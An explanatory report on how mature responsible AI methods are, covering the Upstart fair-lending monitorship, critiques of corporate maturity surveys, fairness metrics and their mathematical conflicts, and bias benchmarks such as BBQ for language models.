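# The maturity of responsible AI methods, and the commitments firms make before the methods exist

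## What responsible AI, a method and a commitment are

Responsible AI refers to the practices and rules that companies and governments use to try to make artificial intelligence fair, safe, explainable, private and accountable. Many companies that build or use AI have published commitments under this heading, often about properties that are hard to measure. For example, *Upholding ethical use of AI and data management*, from the British bank NatWest Group, includes the principle that AI decisions should be explainable to customers and free from unfair bias or discrimination. If an AI decided who gets a loan, then to show that the bank had kept to this principle, someone would have to compare approval rates between groups of applicants, decide how large a gap is too large, and look for another model that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap. They would have to do this again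 after the next update to the model. At one American lender, an outside monitor spent more than three years on this work, and at the end the parties still disagreed about what should count as a pass.

### The dimensions of responsible AI

Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, point out that the field has no universally accepted definition of responsible AI, and that many of the definitions on offer describe what practitioners do without explaining the concept. A serviceable one comes from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of that report, the term means the practices and governance mechanisms whose purpose is to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial and to have them perform as intended. Stanford HAI sorts these into fourteen dimensions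 in three layers:

- What a system should achieve: validity and reliability, privacy, data stewardship, fairness, transparency, explainability, human autonomy, environmental sustainability, factuality.
- How its operators control risk: security, safety, robustness.
- Who answers for it: accountability and liability, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision.

Other lists divide the field differently. Reuel and colleagues use seven dimensions, which they adapted from a European Commission expert group. They treat explainability as part of transparency and put safety measures under reliability. Fairness is a separate category in both lists.

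The following sections cover only fairness, explainability and safety. Stanford HAI defines fairness as protecting civil rights and preventing unjustified discrimination, taking into account how the system is used. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable reason for an output, suited to the person asking. A fraud-detection tool, for instance, might show investigators the main factors behind an alert and tell the merchant plainly why it flagged a transaction. Assessing safety means describing a system's normal behaviour, then working out how departures from it could affect people's health, the environment or political systems, and how operators would notice and respond. Stanford HAI's example is an industrial control system that engineers test under simulated attacks and sensor failures, and that switches to manual control when readings go too far out of range.

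Stanford HAI adds that the standardised data needed to track progress over time do not exist for fairness and explainability. In recent experiments, training a model to do better on one dimension of responsible AI consistently made it worse on others, so a good result for safety is not evidence of a good result for fairness.

### From principle to result, in a credit model

Public statements about responsible AI mix four kinds of thing. A principle names a value. A policy sets out what staff must do to uphold it. A method is a repeatable procedure, with known reliability, for measuring or securing that value in a system. A result is what the method gives for one system. A credit model, which estimates whether an applicant will repay, can illustrate all four.

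NatWest Group's statement about unfair bias is a principle. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* has an even less detailed one: "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Neither specifies how to measure fairness or what level would be sufficient.

NatWest Group's policy requires an ethical impact assessment for every significant use of AI, including credit lending models. A specialist team reviews the assessment, and a panel drawn from across the bank discusses high-risk cases and recommends what to do. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard (2022), an internal rulebook, breaks broad principles such as accountability into goals, gives each goal a set of required steps, and matches the steps with tools. One of the first required steps is an impact assessment early in development, typically when the team is defining its vision of the product. Large American banks also have to satisfy their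 supervisors about how they manage the risk of faulty models, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the latest statement of what supervisors expect. A bank can follow policies like these to the letter and still not know whether its credit model is fair, because an assessment prompts staff to ask that question but doesn't give them a method for answering it.

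One example of a responsible AI method comes from Upstart, an American platform whose AI model evaluates and prices consumer loans, partly from data about borrowers' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, feared that using education data would disadvantage graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. In an agreement published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), Upstart and the two groups appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. The monitor could choose the tests, but they had to determine whether the model had an adverse impact on any legally protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative could predict as well.

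Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) describes the procedure. The monitor first computed the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a lender approved 60 of every 100 white applicants and 51 of every 100 Black applicants (invented figures), the ratio would be 51/60, or 0.85. The monitor treated a ratio under 0.90 as a sign of a gap large enough to matter in practice, a stricter threshold than the 0.80 rule of thumb that American regulators developed for employment. A ratio below 0.90 triggered a search for a version of the model with a smaller gap, though it did not prove a violation of the law. Analysts searched by varying the model's settings and its combinations of input variables. The monitor would recommend a version with a smaller gap only if it did not perform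 meaningfully worse, create significant new gaps for other groups, or become much less accurate at judging the risk of some groups.

The monitor found no quantitative evidence that any single variable was acting as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. It did find significant disparities in approvals for Black applicants, and an alternative model that would have reduced them and would probably have been workable. After one of these reports, Upstart said it believed its model to be "one of the most fair and inclusive in the market", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That can be true despite the disparities, because it compares Upstart with other lenders, but checking it would require the same tests on their models. Few lenders have opened their models in this way. In their closing recommendations,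 the parties asked others to follow Upstart's example and regulators to make more lending data available.

### Four questions for a method

The answers to four questions determine whether a method is mature enough to support a commitment. The questions were written for this report and do not come from a standards body.

1. Is the target defined? People who use the method should agree on what property they are after.
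2. Does the measure track the target? A better score should go with more of the property in real use.
3. Is there a result that counts as good enough? Without a cut-off, a test yields a number and no verdict.
4. Does the method work on current models, in time? A finding about a system that its owner has already replaced comes too late to guide a decision.

Crash testing of cars comes close to meeting every criterion. Its target has been in American law for decades. The purpose of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2008) is to reduce deaths and the severity of injuries among vehicle occupants, and it sets limits on the forces and accelerations that instrumented dummies undergo in test crashes.

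Researchers have used accident statistics to check whether those dummies tell us anything about living drivers. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, a study of a test in which only a quarter of the car's front takes the impact, found that drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal, though the 5% was not statistically significant. An earlier study of a different frontal test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), found a clear trend in the same direction, though not in every group of vehicles, and cars with middling ratings did not always fall between the good and the poor. Even a mature measure therefore tracks its target imperfectly, but crash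 testing stands apart because people outside the laboratory can count deaths to see how large the mismatch is.

The cut-offs are numbers, so an engineer knows before the crash which reading would fail the car. *Guidelines for Rating Injury Measures* (2009), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, uses several measures, including a head injury criterion that combines how violently and for how long the dummy's head accelerates. The boundary between good and acceptable is 560, between acceptable and marginal 700, and between marginal and poor 840.

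On the fourth question, the institute has revised its tests as cars improved. IIHS (2026) reports that few vehicles did well when each test was new, but nearly every new model earned a good rating by the time the institute updated or dropped the test. The institute introduced a tougher side-impact test in 2021 to reflect more severe crashes and changes in SUV design. It ended its roof-strength test in 2022, after the federal government had adopted similar requirements. IIHS estimates that improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. That figure may be too high, since IIHS is judging its own programme and attributes the whole rise in good ratings to the tests, but it is hard to doubt that the improvements saved lives. The oldest of the five tests dates from 1995 and ran for 27 years before it was revised, a pace that suits a product whose design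 changes slowly.

Upstart's credit model does less well on the same questions, even though its monitor had unusually good access. The target came from anti-discrimination law, which at the time covered "disparate impact": a practice could be unlawful for its effects, even without intent to discriminate, if a less harmful one would serve the business. The law is now a less secure basis for that target. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, will no longer use disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's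 reading.

The measures were also incomplete. Relman Colfax could not test for disparities affecting some groups, including American Indian applicants, because the estimates for those groups were too unreliable. Its check for stand-in variables examined inputs one at a time, so it could not detect combinations that the model forms internally.

The parties could not agree on the third question. A less discriminatory model often predicts a little worse, because developers have tuned the existing model to the same metric used for the comparison. The monitor proposed to estimate the range within which the existing model's performance was likely to fall, and to accept any alternative inside that range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. It argued that the monitor's approach would sacrifice too much accuracy, because its business depends on precise predictions.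 The monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that if an alternative had to match the old model exactly, lenders would rarely if ever adopt one and the testing would be mostly a formality. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor could recommend only that the company apply the method to later versions.

### What makes a commitment early

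A commitment is a firm's public statement that it will do something or reach a result, whether or not the law requires it to. It is early when the firm promises a result, a safeguard or a date while at least one of the four questions has no answer. A lender that had promised in 2024 to adopt any fairer model that served its business equally well would have been early, because nobody had settled what "equally well" meant. HSBC (2024), by contrast, says that it does not use AI decision-making for a purpose that it could not justify if people made the decisions. The bank can keep to this without a new measuring technique. "Early" describes timing and does not judge the firm's good faith. Microsoft, for example, set requirements for its teams in the same document in which it called for work on open research questions and gaps in measurement.

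The wording of a commitment determines how much a firm risks by making it early. Contract law has long distinguished a promise to achieve something from a promise to try. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, make this distinction in an article that UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces. A party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a duty of best efforts must make the efforts that a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. Under the next article in UNILEX, which duty a party took on depends on how the contract expresses it, the price and other terms, how risky the result normally is, and how far the other side can influence performance.

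Corporate principles are mostly not contracts, so the distinction between promising a result and promising an effort applies only by analogy, but it helps in reading them. "Free from unfair bias" describes a result. Hang Seng Bank's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Data and AI* promises an effort: "We seek to detect unfair bias and minimize its presence." Microsoft makes the effort compulsory but leaves the outcome open when it writes that its teams "must strive to secure" the goals in its standard. A list of undertakings that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) drew up for Upstart in 2020 includes both kinds. Upstart was to test its model periodically for adverse impact and for accuracy by group, and to give the bureau the results. It was also to research approaches that might produce less discriminatory models. Anyone can check whether the test results arrived, but Upstart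 could have spent a year on research, found no better model, and still kept the second undertaking.

Risk is the factor that matters most for early commitments. The less certain a result is, the more reason there is to read even a confidently worded commitment as a promise of effort, and for AI systems the uncertainty is often large. A promise of effort still requires a method. A bank that seeks to minimise bias needs a measure of bias to know whether it is succeeding, and an outsider judging the bank's effort needs some idea of what a competent firm would have done.

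Companies began to publish AI principles in the late 2010s, and some later released public versions of their internal rules, as Microsoft did in 2022. Groups of developers began to make joint pledges in 2023, and that September individual developers also began to issue frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks from their most capable models. Laws that build on these commitments date from 2025.

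## How companies' responsible AI maturity is scored

A maturity score rates how far an organisation has put responsible AI practices in place. Consultancies and academics adapted the idea from software and project management, where such ratings were common. The score usually comes from a questionnaire filled in by someone at the company, and it describes the company rather than any one AI system.

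### How McKinsey turns answers into a score

The consultancy McKinsey runs a yearly survey whose results are also used in the AI Index. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) draws on responses from about 500 organisations, collected between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were directly responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment, which means many were in effect assessing their own work.

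McKinsey groups the answers into five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text). The last is new this year. Fairness, explainability and safety are not dimensions of their own, so they can affect the score only as parts of the other five. McKinsey then places companies on four levels, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes roughly as follows:

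1. The company has developed foundational practices.
2. It is integrating those practices into the organisation.
3. All necessary practices are in place.
4. Comprehensive and proactive practices are fully operational.

These levels describe stages of adoption. Level 3 also assumes that someone knows which practices are necessary. For fairness in lending, the parties to the Upstart monitorship could not even agree on what counted as a pass. McKinsey doesn't explain in its published summaries how it converts answers into a level or how much weight it gives each dimension.

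The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, which puts the typical company a little past level 2. The average doesn't show how companies are spread across the levels, since a group split evenly between levels 1 and 3 would have the same average as a group entirely at level 2. The two editions also had different respondents and dimensions. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* describes the earlier edition, which drew on more than 750 leaders in 38 countries and had four dimensions. Agent controls were among the weakest areas in the new edition, so adding them may have held the average down, but the change in respondents could have moved it either way.

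Only about 30% of organisations reached maturity level 3 or higher in strategy, governance and agent controls. Responsible AI policies have spread faster. Stanford HAI reports that the share of firms without one fell from 24% to 11%.

When asked what stood in the way of responsible AI, 59% of respondents named gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51%. The share naming technical limitations rose from 32% to 38%. In a separate question about obstacles to using agents at full scale, 36% named gaps in responsible AI tools and controls, far fewer than the 62% who named security and risk concerns. A knowledge gap could mean that staff haven't learned an existing method or that no reliable method exists. The survey categories do not separate the two, and training would help only in the first case.

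### Plans and practice as separate scores

Reuel and colleagues, of Stanford University and the consultancy Accenture, published their scoring rules with their results. In February and March 2024, they surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies with yearly revenue of roughly $500 million or more. They gave each company two scores from 0 to 100.

The organisational score covers governance, training, leadership support and similar matters. For each topic, the executive picks one of several descriptions, ranging from nothing in place to an advanced, fully working programme. The descriptions correspond to five levels worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points, and the score is the average across topics.

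The operational score covers measures applied to the AI systems themselves and follows a stricter rule. A measure earns 100 points if the company requires it for all relevant systems and 0 otherwise, even for partial or occasional use. Reuel and colleagues average these points and convert the result into one of five levels.

On the organisational score, 9% of companies reached the top level, but only 0.8% did on the operational score, and none did on both. The average operational score was around 35, and 7% of companies scored zero. A single combined score would have hidden much of this gap between having a programme and applying it to systems.

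A company can get a higher operational score by not naming a risk it has done little about, because Reuel and colleagues asked about measures only for risks that the company itself had called relevant. Leaving aside the survey's other measures, suppose a company has put four of the six listed reliability measures fully in force and none of the five fairness measures. If it names both risks, it earns 400 points over 11 measures, an average of about 36, which is level 2. If it names only reliability, it earns 400 points over six measures, an average of about 67, which is level 4.

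Companies in the survey that named more risks tended to have lower operational scores. Reuel and colleagues take this as a possible sign that extra risks make mitigation harder. That could be so, but the scoring rule would tend to produce the same pattern by itself. The rule also limits how well the scores measure fairness, because only 29% of companies named discrimination and fairness as a relevant risk, and the operational scores of the rest did not include fairness measures.

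### A higher average with less work on fairness

In a separate set of questions in McKinsey's survey, respondents say which individual risks they consider relevant and which they are actively mitigating. The table gives the shares for four risks in the earlier and later editions, as reported by Stanford HAI.

| Risk | Consider it relevant | Actively mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% → 74% | 55% → 71% |
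| Cybersecurity | 66% → 72% | 53% → 61% |
| Explainability | 40% → 36% | 26% → 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% → 30% | 29% → 22% |

While the average maturity score went up, the share of organisations working to reduce fairness risk fell by seven percentage points, and the share working on explainability fell by three. The explainability decline roughly matches the fall in the share of organisations that considered the risk relevant. For every 100 that did, about 65 were mitigating it in the earlier edition and about 64 in the later one. Fewer organisations also considered fairness risk relevant, and among those that did, the number mitigating it dropped from about 85 in every 100 to 73.

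The change in sample may account for some of this. Companies may also have put AI to uses where fairness matters less, or moved staff to work on inaccuracy and cybersecurity, where mitigation grew strongly. Another reason may be that fairness is difficult to address. In 2021 BCG GAMMA, then the data science arm of the Boston Consulting Group, surveyed senior executives at more than 1,000 large organisations. According to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*, responsible AI programmes typically neglected fairness, along with two other areas, because of this difficulty.

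Whatever the cause, the two trends are compatible. A company can appoint a head of AI governance, adopt a risk policy and write rules for agents, all of which should raise its score, in the same year that it stops testing its models for bias. The rise from 2.0 to 2.3 is therefore not evidence of fairer systems.

### Two lenders with the same score

A company that tests for bias gets the same credit for a poor test as for a good one. For example, two lenders might use identical credit models, each of which approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 45 of every 100 Black applicants. The fairness question in the survey by Reuel and colleagues lists five measures. If both lenders say they require two of them for every relevant system: assessing performance across demographic groups, and using technical methods to reduce bias, each earns 200 of 500 points on fairness. That is an average of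 40 per measure, which falls in level 3.

The first lender runs the Upstart monitor's test on all its applicants before each update. Its adverse impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. This is below the 0.90 threshold, so the lender searches for a less discriminatory model.

The second lender checks how accurately the model predicts repayment by men and by women, but doesn't examine race. It uses only records of people who received loans, which leaves out everyone the model turned down. No result would count as a failure, and the lender has since replaced the version it last checked. Its staff follow the policy and never learn about the gap.

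The first lender can answer all four questions from the previous section, even if its ratio is an imperfect measure of discrimination. The second has defined its target too narrowly to catch the problem, and has no cut-off and no result for its current model. The questionnaire can't distinguish the two lenders because both can truthfully answer that they require a measure. An outside auditor who checked only that each lender followed its own policy couldn't distinguish them either.

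Finding out whether higher scores go with better systems would require comparing the scores with an outcome, as researchers compared crash-test ratings with drivers' deaths. Incidents, meaning cases where an AI system causes harm, are the obvious outcome to use, but the data are weak. In the McKinsey survey, 25% of respondents said that responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17%. Yet the share of organisations reporting any incident stayed at 8%, and among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The 50% figure rests on only about 40 organisations, and a company with better monitoring may notice more of its failures. These figures are therefore not enough to tell whether responsible AI programmes work.

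Results also depend on how a survey defines an incident. *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, from the Indian IT services company Infosys, reports that 95% of companies had AI-related incidents in the past two years, ranging from regulatory breaches to privacy violations and security failures. McKinsey finds incidents at fewer than one in ten companies, so the two are probably measuring different things. Infosys also judges that only 2% of companies meet its own standard for responsible AI.

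The surveys also rank regions differently. BCG found the highest maturity in Europe and North America. Reuel and colleagues found North America and Asia ahead on organisational maturity, with little difference between regions on operational maturity. In the latest McKinsey data, Asia-Pacific (excluding China) leads with 2.5, and North America and Latin America share last place at 2.2. Some disagreement is expected because the years and samples differ, but it is still a reason not to rely heavily on any one ranking.

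### Who runs the surveys

McKinsey, Accenture, BCG and Infosys all sell advice or services that help companies adopt AI, so they have an interest in finding that companies need to improve and that spending pays off. That doesn't make their data false. Reuel and colleagues in particular are open about their method and its limits, and warn that respondents may give answers that make their companies look good and that the people who agree to take part may not be typical.

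McKinsey reports that organisations investing $25 million or more in responsible AI have higher maturity scores and are far more likely to see sizeable profits from AI. It concludes that such investment is "a key enabler of sustained value creation". The correlation is probably real, but budgets of that size are concentrated among the largest companies. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend that much. Large companies also have more specialists and more opportunities to profit from AI, so they might do well on both measures whatever they spent on responsible AI. McKinsey also finds that organisations with the clearest ownership of responsible AI average 2.6, against 1.8 for those with no accountable function. This finding calls for similar caution because having someone in charge may help, but it also counts towards a maturity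 score.

### Whether companies overrate themselves

BCG concluded from its survey that 55% of organisations overestimated the maturity of their responsible AI programmes. It had sorted them into four stages, from lagging (14%) through developing (34%) and advanced (31%) to leading (21%). It appears to have done this using executives' survey answers, without anyone inspecting the systems. If so, the finding shows that executives' general impressions were more favourable than their answers about particular practices.

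Schellman, an American firm that audits and certifies companies, surveyed 525 US professionals who work with AI or its governance. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 74% believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit at the time, while 27% described their governance programme as fully mature. The article's headline says that only 27% "actually are" ready, but Schellman did not audit these organisations. Both figures are respondents' opinions, and they are consistent because a company might pass an audit without a fully mature programme.

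Other answers in the survey are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents said that their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, which is one of the first documents an auditor would probably request. If 74% thought they could pass an audit, then at least 17% of respondents expected to pass but did not report having such a policy. Likewise, at least 30% expected to pass but did not report having procedures for responding to AI incidents.

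Another way to check self-ratings is to look at what companies disclose. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies. A language model read their annual reports, policies and websites and filled in a questionnaire, recording an answer only where the text supported it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The results look much less advanced than McKinsey's:

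- 43.7% said publicly that they had an AI strategy.
- 40% reported oversight of AI by the board or a committee.
- 13% said that they followed a formal AI governance framework.
- 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems.
- 2.7% reported a formal registry of their AI models.

The difference from McKinsey's figures is not a reliable measure of exaggeration. McKinsey surveyed people who work on AI governance or investment, so its sample probably leans towards companies that have some governance. Companies also have good reasons to announce a strategy and few to publish a list of their models, so failing to report a practice is weak evidence that a company lacks it. The Foundation and UNESCO found that 72% of companies did not report any AI impact assessment, but Thomson Reuters summarised the finding as 72% of companies conducting none.

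Of the 836 companies that reported an impact assessment, only 28.7% also reported a policy on human oversight. This low share is telling because these companies had already chosen to disclose something about their controls. An impact assessment can identify a possible harm, but someone still needs the authority to pause or override the system when that harm occurs, and most of these companies had not said publicly who would have it.

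## Measuring and reducing unfair outcomes

Two lenders can truthfully give the same survey answer about bias testing and still run very different tests, because every fairness test involves choices. These choices are easiest to see in a system with only two possible outputs, such as a credit model that approves or refuses applicants.

### Testing a yes-or-no decision

The tester first decides which groups to compare. American consumer lenders generally don't record race, so testers have to estimate it, as the Upstart monitor did. Combinations of groups also matter, because a model might approve women and Black applicants at acceptable rates overall but reject an unusually high share of Black women. These finer groups are smaller, so a few decisions can change their approval rates considerably. In a group of 50 people, five more or fewer approvals change the rate by ten percentage points.

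Next comes the choice of metric. Four are in common use, and for two groups A and B they work as follows:

- The impact ratio, which the Upstart monitor used, is the ratio of approval rates, P(yes | B) / P(yes | A), with A as the comparison group. New York City requires a version of it in audits of hiring tools.
- Demographic parity means equal approval rates: P(yes | A) = P(yes | B). The impact ratio is then 1.
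- Equalised odds means that two rates are the same in both groups. The true positive rate (TPR) is P(yes | would repay), the share of good borrowers whom the model approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is P(yes | would not repay), the share of bad borrowers whom it approves.
- Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value (PPV) is the same in both groups. This is P(repays | yes), the share of approved applicants who repay.

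The third step is to compute the metric, and some metrics need data that the lender doesn't have. The impact ratio and demographic parity require only a record of decisions. For predictive parity, the lender must wait to see which borrowers repay. Equalised odds also depends on whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender can only estimate.

If the gap is too large, developers can change the system at three points. They can adjust the data, for example by giving some past applicants more weight so that group membership and repayment are no longer linked in the training set. They can add a penalty during training that reduces the gap at the expense of some accuracy. Or they can keep the model's scores and move the cut-off, the score needed for approval. A separate cut-off for each group gives the most direct control, but treating applicants differently by race may itself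 be unlawful. After any of these changes, the tester recomputes the metric on fresh data.

### Why the metrics conflict

A lender usually cannot satisfy all of these metrics at once, as Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The paper is about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but the proof applies to any yes-or-no prediction.

Take a group of N applicants, of whom a share p would repay. This share is called the base rate. The model approves TPR × p × N of these good borrowers. For each of them, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV applicants who will not repay, because that is what the positive predictive value means. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the number of bad borrowers, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

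FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If a lending model has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate in two groups, but the share of borrowers who repay differs between them, its false positive rates must differ too. A model therefore can't satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds when repayment rates are unequal, unless it never approves a borrower who would default.

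Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 500 in group A and 200 in group B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay (its TPR), and 80% of the people it approves would repay (its PPV). In group A it approves 400 of the 500 who would repay and 100 of the 500 who would not, for a false positive rate of 20%. In group B it approves 160 of the 200 who would repay and 40 of the 800 who would not, for a false positive rate of 5%. An applicant who would not repay is therefore four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

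The lender could change its decisions for group B and leave group A alone. The table shows what satisfying each of the other metrics would require. The last row assumes the best case, in which the lender finds every good borrower in group B.

| | Approved | Of whom would repay | Impact ratio | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 400 | | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Group B, predictive parity | 200 | 160 | 0.40 | 80% | 5% | 80% |
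| Group B, equalised odds | 320 | 160 | 0.64 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, demographic parity | 500 | 200 | 1.00 | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |

Under equalised odds, half of the loans to group B would go bad, and under demographic parity at least 60% would. Either outcome would cost the lender money and leave many borrowers in group B with debts they can't pay. Predictive parity avoids this, but its impact ratio of 0.40 is far below the Upstart monitor's threshold of 0.90. The lender could also reach demographic parity by approving fewer people in group A, but it would then refuse loans to people who would have repaid them.

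The same conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied, also correctly, that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. Among the 6,150 defendants Chouldechova studied in one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. When base rates differ this much, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. More accurate predictions would shrink the difference, but only perfect predictions would remove it.

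A false positive in this case is a person wrongly rated high-risk, who may face a harsher penalty as a result. In lending, it is a person who gets a loan they can't repay. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these harms, so it can't be used to choose a metric. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit employment or university admissions, where the law may require them, but are hard to justify for predicting crime. She also stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so satisfying a statistical criterion doesn't guarantee a fair outcome.

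*Beyond incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for trading off mutually exclusive fairness criteria, and suggests that it could help to meet conflicting legal duties in credit scoring and criminal justice. Someone must still decide how much each criterion should count.

That person should also ask where the base rates come from. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest records will overstate how often its members reoffend. A tool could then satisfy predictive parity when measured against those records while predicting actual reoffending less accurately for that group.

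### What fairness toolkits automate

Free software now does most of the computation. The two best-known toolkits are Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, which began at IBM. A developer supplies the model's decisions, the true outcomes and each person's group, and the toolkit calculates approval rates and error rates by group. Both toolkits also include methods for adjusting the data, the training or the cut-off. For instance, Fairlearn can find cut-offs that satisfy equalised odds, so the developer does not have to write the optimisation code.

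The toolkits leave the harder decisions to the developer, who has to choose the groups and the metric, judge whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, and decide how large a gap is acceptable. In the example above, a toolkit would produce any of the three versions for group B on request, but it would not detect that one leads to many loan defaults or that another would worry a regulator.

This is a problem if the developer doesn't know that the metrics conflict. According to *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), many people who design and build AI systems are unaware of such tensions because they are unfamiliar with ethics principles or unwilling to engage with them. It adds that accounting for fairness can considerably reduce accuracy and so threaten profits, which gives companies a reason not to examine fairness too closely. A developer who sees a small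 gap on the default metric may honestly report that the model is fair, though another metric in the same package would have shown a large one.

### Bias tests for language models

All of these metrics require decisions that can be counted. A language model might help with a cover letter in one conversation and explain a diagnosis in the next, and most of its answers contain no yes-or-no decision. Researchers have therefore written test questions meant to bring out stereotypes. The best-known set is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), BBQ has 58,492 questions covering nine social dimensions, such as age, disability and ethnicity, and two combinations of them.

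Each question comes with a short context and three possible answers. In a simplified, invented example, a girl and a boy have just joined a maths club, and the model must choose who is good at maths: the girl, the boy or "unknown". The context gives no evidence either way, so the correct answer is "unknown". The stereotypical answer is "the boy". A second version adds that the girl won last year's competition and the boy failed the entry test. The correct answer is now "the girl", and a model that still chooses the boy has let a stereotype override the evidence.

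*MASCRDM* (2026), a paper on compliance risks in model training, gives the formula for the bias score on the ambiguous questions:

Bias score = 100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1)

Here r is the share of stereotypical answers among all answers other than "unknown". If a model answers "unknown" to 80 of 100 ambiguous questions and gives the stereotypical answer to 15 of the other 20, its accuracy is 0.8 and r is 0.75. The score is 100 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 10. A score of 100 means every answer was stereotypical, and zero means the answers didn't lean either way.

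A bias score of zero is easy to misread, because a model that answers "unknown" every time scores zero. A model that picks answers at random also scores zero, since its errors cancel out. Testers therefore report accuracy alongside the bias score and include the second version of each question.

*Decoding the Mind of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models in the original BBQ study (UnifiedQA, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, all now long out of date) tended to choose stereotyped answers when the context was ambiguous, and that some bias remained when the context was clear. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, which combines BBQ with four other tests, and that such tests may no longer be fine-grained enough to separate the leading models.

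One possible reason is that models have learned to answer "unknown" to this kind of question, even though they may still have a preference. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tests for such a preference by removing the "unknown" option, so that models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 have to choose between two people on no evidence. Any consistent preference then counts as latent bias. However, the change worked for only two of BBQ's categories, leaving out race, religion and gender, and few real tasks force a model to guess this way.

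### From test questions to real use

A more basic objection to BBQ and similar benchmarks is that hardly anyone asks a chatbot whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Bias in Language Models*. They checked whether abstract tests of gender stereotypes predict what models do in more ordinary tasks, but they did not run BBQ itself.

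In one abstract test, the researchers gave models unfinished sentences such as "accountant is" and measured how likely the next word was to be male or female. In another, models had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in a sentence about two occupations. For the realistic tasks, the researchers had each model write bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users and exercises for people learning English, all about characters in 40 occupations. They then counted how often the characters were male or female, and compared these results with those of the abstract tests using three measures of bias.

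Of the three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the same one scored as the least biased on all three abstract measures. Across the nine combinations of three measures and three realistic tasks, that model was the least biased in only two, while picking a model at random would have averaged three. The results for four Google models were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that avoided stereotypes in bedtime stories didn't necessarily avoid them in language exercises.

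This small study covers only gender and occupation, in seven models that are now obsolete. But it suggests that a general bias score might not carry over even to similar tasks, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use one to choose a model.

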